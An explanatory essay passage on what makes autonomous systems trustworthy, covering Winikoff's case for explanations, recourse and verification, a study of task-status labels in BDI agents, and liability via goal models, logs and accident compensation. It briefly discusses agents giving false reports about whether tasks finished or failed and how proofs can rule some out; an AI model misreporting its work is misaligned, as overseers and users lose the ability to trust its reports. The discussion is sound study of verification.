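Winikoff argues in The Conversation's *How to make robots that we can trust* that for people to trust an autonomous system, it should not only work well but also be able to explain its decisions, and people need recourse (a way to get compensation when it harms them). He adds that certification may require mathematical verification of how the system decides. He calls these prerequisites educated guesses because nobody had yet run the experiments. His later experiment doesn't support the guess about explanations, since people trusted a robot and a drone about as much without them. Explanations may still matter for whether that trust is justified.

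A goal model gives verifiers something to prove, such as that the agent never tracks a patient without consent, and they can also verify some of the agent's reports about its goals. In *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021) worked with an agent language that removed finished and failed tasks in the same way, so a human teammate couldn't tell whether a task had finished or failed. They added four labels (pending, active, success and failure), then proved that in a model of a delivery drone, a completed task always ends up labelled a success and a blocked one a failure. A similar proof for an assistant would rule out some false reports, but not those based on a false belief.

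Recourse makes it reasonable to rely on a system even though every system sometimes fails. Winikoff suggests that recourse could come through the courts or insurance, but warns that a legal claim may set one person against a multinational company.

A goal model could help a claimant by showing what the system was supposed to do and who was responsible for each part. If an ambulance arrives late, the model and the log may show that the software assigned it within a minute and that the crew then got lost. In that case the software met its requirement and an assumption about the crew failed, so a claim against the software's maker would probably be weak. But the maker may have written the model, and it has an interest in listing difficult duties as assumptions about somebody else. It may also control the log. A claimant would need access to both the model and the log, and some assurance that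 nobody had altered them.

The model is least useful to people whose interests it leaves out. The ambulance goals don't mention cyclists, for example, so if an ambulance knocked one down, the maker could cite the model in its defence. Winikoff suggests, among other options, insurance modelled on New Zealand's accident compensation scheme. This would avoid the problem because injured people don't have to prove fault. However, the scheme covers personal injury, so it wouldn't pay for property damage such as a dirty rug.
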